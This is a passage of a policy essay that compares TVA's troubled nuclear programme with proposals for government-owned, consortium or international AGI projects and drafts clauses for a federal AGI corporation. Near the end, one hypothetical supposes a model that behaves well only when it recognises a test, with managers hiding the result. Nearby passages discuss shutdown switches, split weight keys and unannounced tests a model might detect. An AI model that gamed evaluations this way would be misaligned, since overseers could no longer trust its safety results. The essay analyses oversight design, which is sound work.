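The coal plants and dams had to supply all the power, and TVA had neglected them. It had cut capital spending on the coal plants from $522 million in 1980 to $118 million in 1987 (in 1994 dollars) because it expected reactors to replace much of their output. By the mid-1980s the older plants were breaking down often. A state commission might have questioned the cuts, although several regulated utilities made similar ones.

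### Watts Bar and the people who built it

In 1985 TVA certified that the first reactor at Watts Bar was ready for an operating licence, but the NRC refused to grant one. The NRC had received more than 5,000 concerns from employees about faulty construction and how managers ran the project. Many workers feared for their jobs if they complained to a supervisor, and TVA had hired an outside firm to interview them in confidence.

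The complaints had substance. TVA and the NRC agreed on 28 major corrective programmes, one of which required TVA to replace 457 miles of electrical cable. In some cases TVA certified that it had dealt with a safety problem when, according to the NRC, it had not. At a meeting in October 1994, NRC officials blamed the problems on TVA's inability to manage the project and its lack of quality control. They noticed some improvement the following year.

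The employees' information had an effect because they could take it to the NRC, and TVA could not earn revenue from a reactor without an NRC licence. But that power did not permanently change how managers treated people who raised concerns. In March 2016 the NRC warned TVA that operators at Watts Bar feared retaliation if they reported safety problems.

The NRC could make TVA repair the reactor, but nobody could make it reconsider whether the repairs were worth the money. TVA compared only the cost of finishing with the cost of alternatives, leaving out what it had already spent, which is the right way to decide provided the estimate is honest. In 1990 TVA thought it needed another $476 million. Over the next four years it spent about $1.7 billion and still needed $355 million. At almost any point in those years, the reactor looked nearly finished and therefore cheap to complete.

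In February 1994 TVA calculated that electricity from Watts Bar would cost 2.1 cents a kilowatt-hour in its first year, not counting past spending, and that reducing demand would cost around 3.5 cents. GAO repeated the calculation with TVA's more recent spending and the performance of its other reactors since their restarts, and got 2.8 cents. When GAO assumed another year's delay and used the reactors' much worse performance over their whole lifetimes, it got 5.6 cents. The decision to continue therefore depended on TVA having overcome its past problems. The reactor entered service in 1996, 23 years after construction began, at a cost of about $6.8 billion.

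### Who paid

By 1994 TVA owed $26 billion. GAO compared its finances with those of nine investor-owned utilities nearby:

| Measure in 1994 | TVA | Average of nine neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and dividends as a share of revenue | 35% | 16% |
| Operating cash as a share of spending on plant and common dividends | 57% | 95% |
| Cost of unfinished or idle plant as a share of all plant | 47% | 3% |

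TVA kept its rates flat from 1988, but only by excluding from them $14 billion it had spent on reactors that produced no electricity. Customers paid the interest on that sum, about $833 million a year, while the board put off charging them for the $14 billion itself. GAO estimated that charging for it would increase the revenue TVA needed by at least 9 percent.

Industrial customers' representatives calculated that TVA's basic rate for factories rose from 0.9 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1970 to over 4 cents in 1983, while prices in general rose about two and a half times. Fuel had also become more expensive, so the reactors were only part of the cause. Factories closed or moved, and TVA's industrial sales fell by about a third between 1979 and 1993.

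A household could not do the same, and the local bodies distributing TVA's power found it difficult. When Memphis looked for other suppliers in the late 1980s, TVA offered the city concessions. It also began requiring distributors to give ten years' notice before leaving, up from four. The Four County cooperative in Mississippi gave notice in December 1993 and received 22 offers from other suppliers. It expected to save about 25 percent, but could not leave for ten years. The fence around TVA's service area had originally protected private utilities from TVA, but in 1992 Congress also allowed TVA to refuse to carry a competitor's electricity to almost any customer inside it.

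TVA strongly disagreed with GAO's report, saying that it could service its debt and that the comparison with companies that issued shares was unfair. It has been right about the debt so far, since the federal rescue that GAO feared has not happened. But GAO had counted the companies' dividends as well as their interest, so the way they raised money does not explain the gap.

In 1997 TVA adopted a plan to recover most of the idle reactors' cost from customers and, according to GAO, to halve its debt to about $14 billion by 2007. It recovered some of the cost but missed its own debt target, and nobody outside the corporation could penalise it for that. The Electricity Forum's *TVA may face debt cap* reported that it still owed about $25.2 billion in 2008.

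### Would a regulated utility have done better?

Most American utilities made the same forecasting error. About half of all the reactors they ordered never ran. Ten of TVA's seventeen never ran, a proportion close to that of Virginia Power, an investor-owned neighbour that cancelled four of its eight.

Some of the worst failures were in the Midwest, where states regulated the utilities. In 1984 Public Service Indiana abandoned its Marble Hill plant after spending about $2.5 billion, and Consumers Power stopped work at Midland in Michigan after spending even more. The owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio converted an almost finished reactor into a coal-fired plant. GAO itself noted that many utilities with state regulators had got into trouble by building too many reactors.

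The Washington Public Power Supply System was a public body created by publicly owned utilities in Washington State, whose own boards generally set the rates that would pay for its plants. The system began five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others. Its failure therefore supports the view that public utilities need outside regulators. It also shows that bond investors can lose money on a public corporation when no one guarantees its debt.

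Private ownership and state regulation had a clearer effect on who paid. Shareholders in the Indiana and Michigan companies took large losses, whereas TVA passed almost all the cost of its cancelled reactors to customers. The nine neighbouring utilities also wrote off failed projects sooner, so less of that cost remained on their books in 1994. The comparison is somewhat biased in their favour, because Kentucky Utilities had no reactors and American Electric Power had few.

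A better test would compare utilities that ordered reactors in the same years on similar forecasts, grouped by who owned them and who approved their rates. It would measure how long each kept building after its own forecasts fell and how much it spent on reactors that never ran. If regulated companies stopped sooner, after adjusting for the size of their programmes and the growth of their regions, the missing checks probably cost TVA money; if not, TVA mostly shared an industry-wide mistake.

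Operating records also help, because falling demand does not explain why a finished reactor breaks down. TVA's five licensed reactors had produced only 38 percent of their potential output since they first started, while the American average for much of the 1980s was close to 60 percent. That gap points to TVA's management. But the three reactors it had restarted by 1991 then averaged 66 percent, although TVA still had the same charter and no rate commission. Weak outside checks therefore cannot be the whole reason for the earlier failures. They better explain why TVA took so long to correct those failures and why customers bore the cost.

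GAO's suggestions in 1995 included putting TVA's wholesale rates under the federal energy regulator, creating a federal utility commission for it, and enlarging its board. Congress chose the larger board in 2004, although GAO had warned that it might make the same decisions as the old one because it would have no shareholders to answer to.

### Clinch River and the old ceiling

TVA has continued to rely on forecasts that proved wrong. In 2011 the board approved finishing one of the two reactors at Bellefonte for $4.9 billion because it expected the region to need the reactor by 2020. By 2015 TVA had lowered its forecast of annual demand growth from 3 percent to 1 percent, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN. In May 2016 the board put the site up for sale, as ENR's *TVA Entertains Options to Reuse Alabama Mothballed Nuke Site* reported, and the chief executive said that TVA would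 need no large plants of this kind for twenty years. The second Watts Bar reactor started up that year. Completing it cost about $4.7 billion, nearly twice the estimate the board approved in 2007.

The plan TVA adopted in August 2026 at least gives a range for the new capacity it will need by 2040, 11 to 32 gigawatts, instead of a single forecast like the one GAO criticised in 1978. Small reactors may supply some of that capacity, and on 29 September 2026 the NRC approved construction of one at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge. *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), the commission's announcement, says the review took fourteen months and finished four months early. The reactor would produce 300 megawatts, less than 3 percent of the low end of TVA's range.

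TVA has been more cautious this time. It has a permit for a single reactor and can learn from Ontario Power Generation, which is further along with the same design. BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor* reports that the Department of Energy is providing $400 million towards a project that could cost billions, and that TVA expects the reactor to enter service in December 2033. TVA had not announced a start date for construction when it received the permit.

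The NRC, which did most to correct TVA in the 1980s, is under presidential orders to speed up its reviews. A faster review is not necessarily careless. The NRC's staff found that the Clinch River application met every requirement, and TVA will need a separate licence before the reactor can run. But after *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the NRC's commissioners at will, as he can TVA's directors, so he could replace people on either side if the two agencies disagreed.

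By contrast, inflation has made the debt ceiling stricter without any action by Congress. The ceiling was still $30 billion in September 2025, according to TVA's *Debt and Other Obligations*. The TVA Office of the Inspector General once calculated that the 1979 limit would have had to exceed $90 billion to keep up with inflation. Even at $2,000 per kilowatt, 11 gigawatts of new capacity would cost $22 billion. TVA could pay for some of that by raising rates, or buy power from other companies' plants. If it wants to borrow most of the money, it will probably have to ask Congress for a higher limit, and explain its building plans, for the first time since 1979.

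## Proposals for a state role in building AGI

A single AI project may soon cost far more than the TVA's whole nuclear programme did. If computing budgets keep growing at their recent pace, training the largest AI model will cost $1 trillion by the end of this decade, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Many of the people planning for such spending expect it to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. They disagree about how much of AGI development a government should own, pay for or direct.

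A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model, so an owner who can't keep the weights secure doesn't really control it. There are five main proposals:

| Proposal | Who owns the models | Who directs their use | Who pays | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project-style programme | The US government | The president and his officials | Taxpayers | A rival state gets AGI first |
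| National partnership | Private companies | Their managers | Companies, with federal money for shared work | Power and computing shortages let China overtake |
| Multilateral project | An international organisation | Member states, with the US holding 52% of votes | Member states and other investors | One country alone controls the most powerful AI |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | The company's board, under government rules | Investors | States shut out of AGI race or fight for it |
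| Regulated private development | Private companies | Their managers, under government rules | Investors and customers | Accidents and misuse, without state control of AI |

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes this recommendation and works out how to make a government-run project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one.

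Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act instead of buying the AI companies. The act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. If the government took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a leading model. She notes that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

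A Manhattan Project for AGI could give control of the technology to a president whom hardly anyone could check. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a few congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

As a safeguard, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would authorize to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous capabilities. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. But after *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the board's members at will, so the board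 could restrain the project's managers much better than it could restrain the president.

### A national partnership

*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay by the politics student Benson Pham in Hamiltonian Journal, proposes a federally chartered "National AGI Consortium". Pham worries that Chinese models are only months behind American ones and that new data centres can wait up to seven years for a connection to the grid. The consortium would help companies obtain permits, electricity and computing time. It would also fund research that no single company has enough reason to pay for, such as ways to test whether a model is safe.

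One of Pham's models is SEMATECH, a group of fourteen American chip makers formed in the 1980s to catch up with Japan. The companies paid half of its $200 million annual budget and the Defense Department paid the rest. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and in 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after 1996. Pham's consortium would likewise be barred from developing AGI products of its own. Companies would hold most of the seats on its board and match the federal funding, and Congress would have to reauthorise it every five years.

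Pham thinks the most serious objection is that companies would capture the programme for their own benefit. He replies that independent audits and competition for contracts would make this difficult. But he also wants to spread the consortium's work across states with power plants, defence factories and research universities, so that their representatives will defend it in Congress, where they would also vote on whether to renew it. The TVA won over farm groups in a similar way, and those groups went on to shape its policies.

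### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought proposes giving the work of building AGI to an international organisation modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Comsat once managed. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the models.

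The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15 percent, and countries that agreed not to train leading models would get 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If votes matched these shares, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points more of the vote and the support of at least five other founders.

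The other members would hold only 48 percent of the vote, so they could never outvote the United States. Forethought therefore proposes giving every founder access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres. It also proposes encrypting the model's weights, if this is technically feasible, and dividing them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. Splitting the stored weights would not by itself protect the copy that a data centre needs to run the model.

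Bostrom doubts that international projects can move quickly enough or keep secrets with staff from many countries. He notes that Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building a rival system. Forethought shares some of his worry about bureaucracy, but replies that a small group of founders could reach agreement sooner and that the American majority would speed up most decisions.

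The United States has less obvious reasons to join. It would owe $520 billion towards a $1 trillion training run, since founders invest in proportion to their equity, and it would accept limits on what it could do with the result. Forethought answers that joining would let the United States share the cost and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely now, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close.

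### Companies that anyone can invest in

Bostrom wants private companies to develop AGI, with shares that people and governments anywhere can buy. In one version a single "AGI Corp" would lead, and in another several companies would compete. Even rival states could invest, with any one country perhaps limited to 20 percent. The host government would set safety rules and could forbid a product or halt development. It would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

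Bostrom argues that ownership through shares would be fairer to the world than American state ownership, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would have a worldwide coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership today is between 0.90 and 0.92.

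This comparison works better for profits than for control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while other shares, which might go to founders, carry 1,000. A founder with a million of the 1,000-vote shares could outvote the holders of 999 million ordinary shares.

A government might also break its promise once AGI became valuable enough. Bostrom proposes several ways to deter it from seizing the company. Influential shareholders at home and abroad would oppose a seizure, and the company would keep some data centres overseas. Foreign governments could jointly hold keys that shut down those in the United States. But keeping data centres overseas would also make it harder for US safety regulators to close them, and Bostrom wants the government to keep the power to stop the company while giving up the power to take it.

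The industry has since moved a little closer to his model. The AI company Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, raising about $81 billion, according to the newsletter writer Goble in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*.

### Private companies under regulation

Governments could also regulate AI developers instead of owning them. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues against both government control and ownership, and says every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for them. Some AI executives, by contrast, have asked for federal regulation.

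Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. But the government can provide that help without owning the companies. Bostrom points to private arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, where the government places its own staff in factories, controls what foreigners may see and can have its orders filled first.

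The US government already has considerable power over AI companies in which it has no stake. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive and got permission to restore access at the end of the month, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*.

### Whether to have one project or several

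A company that stops to test a dangerous model may lose its lead to a competitor. Suppose the leading American developer is three months ahead of the next American company and a year ahead of any foreign one. It can pause for about three months before an American rival catches up. If the American companies merged into one project, that project could pause for up to a year. Forethought thinks even a few months could be very valuable at a critical point. A single project would also have fewer sites to guard.

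These benefits depend on the project's leaders wanting to slow down. The commission recommended a race in 2024, and leaders who thought China was close behind might use the combined chips to go faster. Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to keep the option of giving up the race if they find that they can't build AGI safely. A regulator with the legal power could also order all American companies to pause at once, without merging them. Bostrom doubts that ordinary rule-making would be fast enough, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force or officials inside the companies.

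A single AGI project could help the people who run it seize power. Today, a leader attempting this needs soldiers, police and analysts, some of whom may refuse. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate much of their work. Someone could still refuse if several companies had comparable models, or if a company and a government each needed the other's consent. Forethought relies on other countries to provide this check, but admits that its proposed project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

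### What governments had done by late 2026

The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The executive order compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is scientific research, for which the Department of Energy is building an AI platform using its seventeen national laboratories, their supercomputers and federal data. Pham complains that the programme has no way to draw on private companies' ability to build on a large scale.

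The government has also bought stakes in companies. In August 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for 10 percent of the chip maker Intel. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed giving the government 5 percent of his company, then worth about $42.6 billion. Under his plan, other leading developers would contribute similar stakes, and a public fund would hold them all. The talks were at an early stage. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* says that a deal would probably need an act of Congress and that the administration had not discussed a stake with Anthropic.

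A 5 percent stake in OpenAI might make the government a more lenient regulator, though it would not let the government direct the company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests putting such shares in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights, and stating that the government will not automatically rescue the companies. Lenders might not believe that statement, since they ignored a similar disclaimer from Fannie Mae.

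Other governments are getting involved in different ways. Kalash cites reports that India might take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. The European Union is raising money for large AI computing centres, and Gulf states are investing their sovereign wealth in AI.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The accord calls for the companies to assess their models' risks, monitor the models' abilities and behaviour themselves, and accept outside reviews. Signing was voluntary, and the accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* Trump has ruled out federal regulation.

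Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says it will also review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses under existing powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not operate as a research laboratory.

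Some of the government's critics want it to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Ackerman might support a federal corporation that took over the existing companies, but one chartered to build AGI would do the opposite of what Ansari wants.

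### The missing proposal for a federal AGI corporation

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a federal corporation to build AGI. The title of Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* suggests one, but the article is a short opinion piece and does not set out a charter. Kim compares today's technology executives to Henry Ford, who tried to buy the government's factories at Muscle Shoals in 1921, and reports calls for more public management of computing, electricity and data. He mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety was at risk.

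Forethought's plan includes a draft treaty, but it is for an international organisation. Hastings-Woodhouse designs safeguards for a project under the government's direct control. Pham's consortium would at least have a federal charter, although it could not build AGI itself. He calls his plan a rudimentary framework, and it doesn't specify who could appoint or dismiss the directors.

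## What a charter for a federal AGI corporation would have to settle

A member of Congress who wanted a federal corporation to build AGI would have to base its charter largely on older ones. This section assumes the corporation would train large models, run them in data centres, and sell access to them to companies and government departments. Nearly every clause has a precedent, but not all of the precedents are worth copying.

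### Ownership

If the Treasury owns every share, no private investor can press for a risky release to raise profits. But taxpayers bear every loss, as they did when the government sold the Defense Plant Corporation's steelworks in Utah for a quarter of their cost. Mixed ownership brings in private money and investors who have a reason to watch how managers spend it. Those investors will want votes in return, and at Comsat they elected four directors for every one the president appointed.

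A charter can allocate votes separately from equity. With share classes like those Bostrom suggests, the Treasury could hold most of the votes but only a small part of the equity. Kim mentions proposals to give citizens a share of AI companies' profits through non-voting stock. Investors with few votes would probably pay less for their shares or count on a government rescue.

Congress could also buy into existing companies instead of starting a new one. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the federal government to take 50 percent of AI companies. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that this would give the government major control and an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. The objection applies to any large public stake. Lenders would also notice that incentive, as Fannie Mae's lenders did.

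### Removing directors after *Slaughter*

If the charter doesn't say how directors can be removed, as TVA's doesn't, the president can dismiss them at will, and voters can hold him responsible for what they do. A charter that allows removal only for cause, as the law does for the Postal Service's governors, gives directors more freedom to disagree with the president, but courts may strike down that restriction. If investors elect most of the board, the president can't dismiss those directors, who answer to shareholders.

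No court has considered a body like this, so any argument for a for-cause removal clause has to be inferred from what *Slaughter* left open for offices without executive power. The Supreme Court cited an earlier opinion by Justice Scalia, who saw no strict constitutional bar to a "branchless" agency without governmental power.

A corporation that only built and sold models could claim to be such an agency. It would not give anyone orders, and customers who disliked its terms could buy from OpenAI or Anthropic, which puts it in a better position than the Postal Service. Its directors would have a serious argument, though they would probably still lose because of *Myers*.

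Some duties would weaken the case for protecting the corporation's directors from removal by the president. If the corporation chose military targets or analysed intercepted messages, it would be doing work that the president directs as commander-in-chief. Selling a model to the Pentagon, which then decides how to use it, is closer to what Lockheed Martin does. Regulatory powers would weaken the case most, because a corporation that licensed other developers, rationed chips or stopped rival training runs would look much like the FTC. A drafter who wants protected directors should therefore give those jobs to departments. The armed forces might still be the largest customer, and if the corporation's engineers had to keep a model running, it would be harder to distinguish supplying the model from operating it.

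The White House reads *Slaughter* broadly. *Trump fires Election Assistance Commission members ahead of midterms* (Erickson and Banco, 2026) reports that the White House dismissed two Democratic commissioners in July and that the remaining Republican resigned. A White House official cited the ruling as precedent. The commission mainly gives states information, accredits testing laboratories and certifies voting systems. The dismissals don't show what courts will accept, but directors of an AGI corporation should expect to have to sue to keep their seats.

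Congress could also plan for the possibility that courts strike down the for-cause clause. The charter might then allow the corporation to keep serving existing customers but bar it from starting another large training run until Congress votes again. Courts would probably respect that instruction, but it would give a competitor who wanted to halt the corporation a reason to challenge the clause.

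A charter can include protections that don't limit the president's power to remove directors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum rules, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation for more posts. Suppose a board has nine seats, no more than five of them for one party, and needs seven votes to start a large training run. A president who dismissed all four directors from outside his party would have five votes left and would need the Senate to confirm at least two more people from outside the party. According to the report, such rules can leave an agency slow or unable to act. That risk is acceptable for starting a dangerous training run, but stopping one should need only a few votes.

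### Choosing the chief executive

The charter would have to settle whether the president or the board appoints the corporation's head. Presidents chose postmasters general until 1970, so voters knew who was responsible for the mail. But a president who appoints the head of an AGI corporation can largely bypass its board. If the board chooses, as at TVA, it can look for technical ability, and a president who wants someone else must first change the board.

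That obstacle may have weakened. A board-appointed chief executive would have to count as an "inferior" officer, one whom a superior supervises, and courts have traditionally assumed that whoever appoints such an officer may dismiss them. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* raises the question of whether the president may now dismiss inferior officers directly. In autumn 2026, an appeals court was due to consider Trump's attempt to fire two immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*. The attorney general appoints those judges, so the outcome could also affect a board-appointed chief executive.

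A court might also decide that the chief executive of an AGI corporation is too powerful to be an inferior officer. The president would then have to appoint the chief executive with the Senate's consent. The charter could reduce this risk by requiring the board to approve the chief executive's main decisions, so that the directors actually supervise the position.

### Finance

TVA may owe at most $30 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, according to a count by the technology site Tom's Hardware. That is about 24 times TVA's limit.

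The market for computing is large enough to support a sizable business. WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026) reports that xAI leased about 15 percent of its computing power to Anthropic for $15 billion a year. By comparison, the TVA's total sales revenue was $6.6 billion over six months (TVA 2026).

Computer chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than dams. If $100 billion of chips lasts five years, it loses $20 billion of its value each year, while a dam that cost the same and lasted fifty years would lose $2 billion. Interest at 5 percent would add $5 billion a year to either. The AGI corporation would need about $25 billion a year from customers before it paid for electricity or staff, and it would have to commit the money before it knew how well its model worked. It could hardly finance itself in its early years, so it would depend on Congress, the Treasury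 or private investors, and whoever supplied the money could set conditions.

Annual appropriations give Congress the most control but make long-term contracts difficult. Under a debt ceiling, the corporation returns to Congress only when it nears the limit. TVA is now nearing its $30 billion limit, having ended its last financial year owing $24 billion, according to Shober's *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit*. *TVA meeting with members of Congress about raising $30B debt ceiling* (Dassow, 2026) reports that TVA executives have been meeting members of Congress. TVA's finance chief says new bonds would cost customers less than having other companies finance its plants. Shober, who works for an environmental group, sees no reason to hurry. Appalachian Voices, another environmental group, wants Congress to pass a transparency law first (*More guardrails for TVA before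 it gets to spend more money!*, 2026).

When Congress doubled TVA's borrowing limit in 1979, it lost for decades the leverage that came with approving increases. It could raise an AGI corporation's limit in smaller steps, each after an audited report on costs and safety. But each vote could also delay the corporation's work while private competitors kept building.

### Regulators and auditors

Britain's Atomic Energy Authority was responsible for the safety of its own reactors until 1990, whereas TVA needs a licence from the NRC. Hastings-Woodhouse would put the main safeguard inside an AGI project. Her expert board would vote by supermajority each time before staff trained a model, refined it after training, used it internally, or gave it access to more systems or data. For each vote, engineers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is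 safe for a particular use.

One of Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The department must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas the managers of her project could not reject those of their own board.

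An internal board would see more of the corporation's work than an outside regulator. But if its members were also responsible for sales, they would be judging their own product, as the Atomic Energy Authority did. Requiring a licence from an outside regulator avoids that conflict but adds some delay. The requirement should also apply to private developers, so that neither they nor the corporation gains from looser rules.

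Congress may write general AI rules before it writes a charter. Sanders plans to revive a bill in January that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and make companies suspend advanced work until regulators set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill would also ban AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions. If that ban covered the corporation, the corporation might not be able to build AGI.

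Auditing classified work is harder than auditing accounts. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that GAO or an ordinary inspector general has the technical knowledge to do it, and suggests a special inspector general like those for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. Every extra person with access to the models adds some risk of theft. A president can also dismiss an inspector general, who is part of the executive branch.

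An auditor who works for Congress could be safer from presidential control. The Supreme Court wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and distinguished investigative and informative powers from the power to take people to court. A GAO technical office with security clearances could probably remain independent of the president as long as it only investigated and reported, which means it could not order the corporation to stop a training run.

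### Orders and custody

An AGI charter would have to cover both formal orders and the kind of private requests that British ministers preferred. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would let the president halt training immediately and would limit the board to questions of technical safety. The board would have no say in how the government used a safe model, though that may be the most dangerous decision.

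The charter could set different rules for stopping the system and for putting it to a new use. The president could stop it without anyone else's approval. A new government use could require a written order, which the president would publish or, if it was secret, send to congressional committees. The directors would then vote on whether the order was lawful. This process would create a record and make private pressure riskier, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency and require engineers to judge questions of law.

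The charter must also settle what happens to the models if the corporation closes. If they pass to a department, the president gains direct control of them and therefore has a reason to close the corporation. Selling them recovers some money but may strengthen a company that is already dominant. Deleting them prevents later misuse only if nobody has kept a copy. A fourth option is to encrypt them and divide the keys among several bodies until Congress decides, much as Forethought proposes for the founding countries in its plan. The default matters because a corporation can be abolished without an ordinary statute, as the RFC was by a reorganisation plan.

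### Two sample charters

These two hypothetical charters combine the choices in different ways:

| Clause | Wholly owned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Treasury holds all | Treasury 20%, private investors 80% |
| Board | President appoints nine, with the Senate's consent; six make a quorum | Investors elect seven; president appoints four |
| Removal | President, for stated faults only | Investors remove their seven; president removes his four at will |
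| Chief executive | Board chooses | Board chooses |
| Large training runs and releases | Seven votes and an outside licence | Eight votes and an outside licence |
| Borrowing | Up to $50 billion from the Treasury | No limit and no federal guarantee |
| Government use | Written presidential order, notice to Congress and a board vote | Contract that the board approves |
| Audit | Technical office at GAO | Technical office at GAO |
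| If dissolved | Models stay encrypted until Congress decides | Sale only to a buyer the regulator approves |

In the mixed corporation, the president's four directors could together block a training run or release. The president's three directors at Comsat had no such veto. Under *Lebron*, the wholly owned corporation would be part of the government and would have to respect customers' constitutional rights. The mixed corporation would be private, so it could refuse a customer because of his politics unless another law prevented it.

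### A president orders a use the board thinks unlawful

Suppose the president orders the wholly owned corporation to search Americans' private messages for political opponents, five of its nine directors vote to refuse, and the president tries to fire them. If the charter's clause allowing dismissal only for cause is valid, a court can keep them in office while it examines the order, as courts kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve Board while she challenged her removal. Their refusal would be poor grounds for dismissal if the order was unlawful, but might be good grounds if the court found it lawful.

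If the clause is invalid, the president can dismiss all five that day. The remaining four don't make a quorum, so nobody can approve the order until the Senate confirms at least two replacements. That protection fails if the board has delegated its powers to the chief executive, as the Postal Service's governors had before the mail-ballot order. An AGI charter should forbid the board to delegate this decision. It should also keep the models on the corporation's own computers, because a department with a copy would not need the corporation's consent. But the armed forces may insist on running models on their own secure networks.

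Employees might also refuse orders. The New Republic's *Trump Is Tightening His Corrupt Grip on the U.S. Postal Service* quotes a postal union leader who fears a new board could direct his members to follow procedures they think unlawful or unethical. The Postal Service needs many people to carry out an order about ballots, but a few engineers might be enough to run an AI search.

The mixed board could decline the contract. The president could not dismiss its seven elected directors, but he could threaten the company's other federal contracts or restrict its exports, and shareholders might prefer to give in. The directors could also refuse a lawful request that most voters would support.

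### Managers conceal a failed safety test

Suppose engineers find that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, but managers leave the result out of the safety case and the board approves the next training run. Protecting directors from removal doesn't help here, because they don't know that anything is wrong.

Managers of the wholly owned corporation might fear disappointing a president who wanted to beat China, and they could classify the result. Managers of the mixed corporation might want to protect the share price. Investors could sue over a misleading statement under securities law, but probably only after the truth came out.

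Employees might expose the problem, as they did at Watts Bar. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes emergency pauses that would let even junior staff briefly halt a training run, though a longer pause would need more senior approval. A three-person panel from outside the employee's chain of command would hear technical objections, and a representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. She also notes that the law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but that the danger from an unfinished model may be hard to prove. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

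Under either charter, the regulator should also run its own unannounced tests, since it can't rely on a company to report results the company wants to hide. Even these tests may fail if the model can detect them.

### The corporation needs $100 billion in a year

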